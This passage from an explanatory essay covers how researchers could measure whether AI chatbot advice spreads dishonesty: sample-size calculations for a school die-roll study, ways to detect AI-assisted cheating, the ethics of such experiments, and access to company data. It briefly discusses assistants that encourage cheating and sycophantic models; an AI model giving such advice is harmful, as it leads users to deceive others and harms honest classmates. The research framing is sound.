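where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sixes in the two arms. For 20% and 22%, this gives 7.85 × 0.3316 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 pupils per arm. The answer is the same for a rise from 20% to 22% as for a fall from 22% to 20%.

That figure treats pupils as independent, but classmates resemble one another, so 20 pupils from one class reveal less than 20 from different classes. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between classes. If it is 0.05 and 20 pupils in each class roll the die, the required number grows by a factor of

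1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95,

to about 12,700 per arm, or roughly 630 classes.

Mixed classes are less efficient because only ten pupils in each have the ordinary assistant. The factor falls to 1.45, so about 9,400 of these pupils are enough, but finding them takes about 940 classes. The whole study would need nearly 1,600 classes with more than 31,000 pupils. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides general methods for planning such experiments.

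An intraclass correlation of 0.05 is probably too high. When 20% of reports are sixes, about 4% of pupils are full liars. A correlation of 0.05 would require the share of full liars to vary between classes with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which is a lot when the average is 4%. With a correlation of 0.01, about 7,700 pupils per arm would be enough if 20 in each class rolled the die.

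Having each pupil report several rolls would help more. If everyone reported ten rolls, and full liars claimed a six every time, the original 6,500 would drop to about 1,900 before adjusting for classes. But some liars would avoid such an unlikely result, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

Even the full-sized study could reliably detect only a large spillover. If reported sixes fall from 22% to 20%, the share of pupils who are full liars falls from 6.4% to 4%, so more than a third of them have become honest without using the new assistant. The effect in the earlier worked example, where AI advice turned 0.07% of the population into liars, is far smaller. Detecting it would take about 7.5 million independent people in each arm, each reporting one roll. An experiment in schools could show whether spillovers are large in a place where they seem likely, but it couldn't rule out small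 effects across a whole country.

### Detecting cheating that nobody caught

Cheating on schoolwork matters more to schools than lying about dice rolls, but it is harder to measure. Counting only the pupils whom teachers catch would miss most of it, and the count would also change if teachers became stricter. Software that claims to recognise AI-written text isn't a good substitute. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, cite a test in which such detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers on average. Random assignment would spread these errors about evenly between the groups being compared, but a school could still punish an innocent pupil because of one.

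Group results can reveal cheating without identifying anyone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares two kinds of maths questions: word problems, which pupils can easily paste into a chatbot, and problems with graphs, which they can't. After ChatGPT came out, the time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests but did not change in supervised ones. Better teaching of word problems would presumably have reduced the time in both, so the result suggests that pupils used AI for some of the work, though this is cheating only where the rules forbid it.

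Exam marks can be harder to interpret. In the Brown University class described earlier, the average fell from 95.7 on a take-home exam to 48.8 on a supervised one. The correlation between students' marks on the two exams was only 0.06, while Topaz and Bahl's simulations of honest classes gave 0.4 to 0.7. Nerves or a harder exam would have lowered most marks but changed the students' ranking much less. Widespread cheating on the first exam could explain the low correlation, but so could a second exam that tested very different material. Topaz and Bahl conclude that they can't tell from the marks which of these happened, or who cheated.

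Similar answers are another clue. At Brown, many students proved one result with the same roundabout argument, which ChatGPT also produced when the professor gave it the questions. Some study partners handed in nearly identical papers with the same mistakes. Shared mistakes were good evidence of copying before chatbots, but now they may only mean that two students asked the same AI, which is another example of the common-shock problem.

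To tell whether friends copied from each other or got the same mistake separately from a chatbot, researchers could ask the chatbot the same question hundreds of times and record how often its answers share that mistake. If friends' papers share it more often than the chatbot's answers do, and more often than the papers of classmates who don't know each other, copying is the more likely explanation. Friends who worked from a single chatbot conversation would still look like copiers, though.

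### Bad advice and better advice

The most direct experiment would give some pupils an assistant that encourages cheating, but this would be hard to justify. In the laboratory, adults agreed to take part, and their lies cost the researchers a few pence. At school, a pupil who followed the advice could fail a course, and honest classmates could lose places to those who cheated. An experiment on spillovers is also designed to affect people who never use the assistant, so consent from the users alone isn't enough.

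*Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their feeds without seeking their specific consent. The changes altered the emotions users expressed, and the study drew strong criticism when it became public.

Assigning better advice avoids most of these objections. In the school study, nobody gets a worse assistant than they already had, and the researchers can give everyone the new version afterwards if it works. The comparison also helps schools and companies decide whether to replace their current assistants. The researchers should still tell pupils and parents that a study is under way, although revealing exactly what the die measures would spoil it.

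With this alternative, the new assistant might not affect even its own users. In the experiments by Leib and colleagues, written advice to be honest had no detectable effect on the people who read it. If the assistant doesn't change its users' behavior, there is no effect to spread to their classmates, and finding no spillover would tell researchers nothing about how dishonesty spreads. Researchers should therefore first test the assistant on its users in a smaller trial. Even a successful study would not show how far bad advice spreads, since dishonest examples may spread more easily than honest ones.

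### What only AI companies can provide

Outside researchers can build their own chatbot, as the hospital team did with a start-up, and link people's conversations to what those people did next. But for the chatbots most people use, only the company knows which version each person had and what replies they got, and only the company can decide who gets a new version first.

If a company already plans to release a less sycophantic model, it could randomly choose which schools or towns get it early. This would cost little, and nobody would get worse advice than they would have otherwise. Companies often test changes on randomly chosen individual users, but these tests can't measure spillovers unless the share of users who get the change also varies between groups.

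Logs cover only people who use the product, so measuring spillovers also requires data on how non-users behave. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on logs alone to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

European law may give researchers access to some of this data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status and that OpenAI has four months to comply. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that approved researchers may request public and non-public data from services in this category.

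The access may be narrow. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, but someone who asks whether to pad an expense claim may never trigger a search. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data, and that the rules leave unclear which kinds of non-public data platforms must provide. The right to request data also doesn't require a company to run an experiment.

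Researchers can get some conversations from users instead of the companies, because EU law entitles users to copies of their own data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them to researchers. A similar study could ask donors to do a die-roll task and compare the results with the advice they had received. But people who have used ChatGPT to cheat have a good reason not to donate their conversations, and the advice donors received would depend on what they had chosen to ask. To study spillovers, the researchers would also have to recruit the donors' friends, including those who have never used a chatbot.
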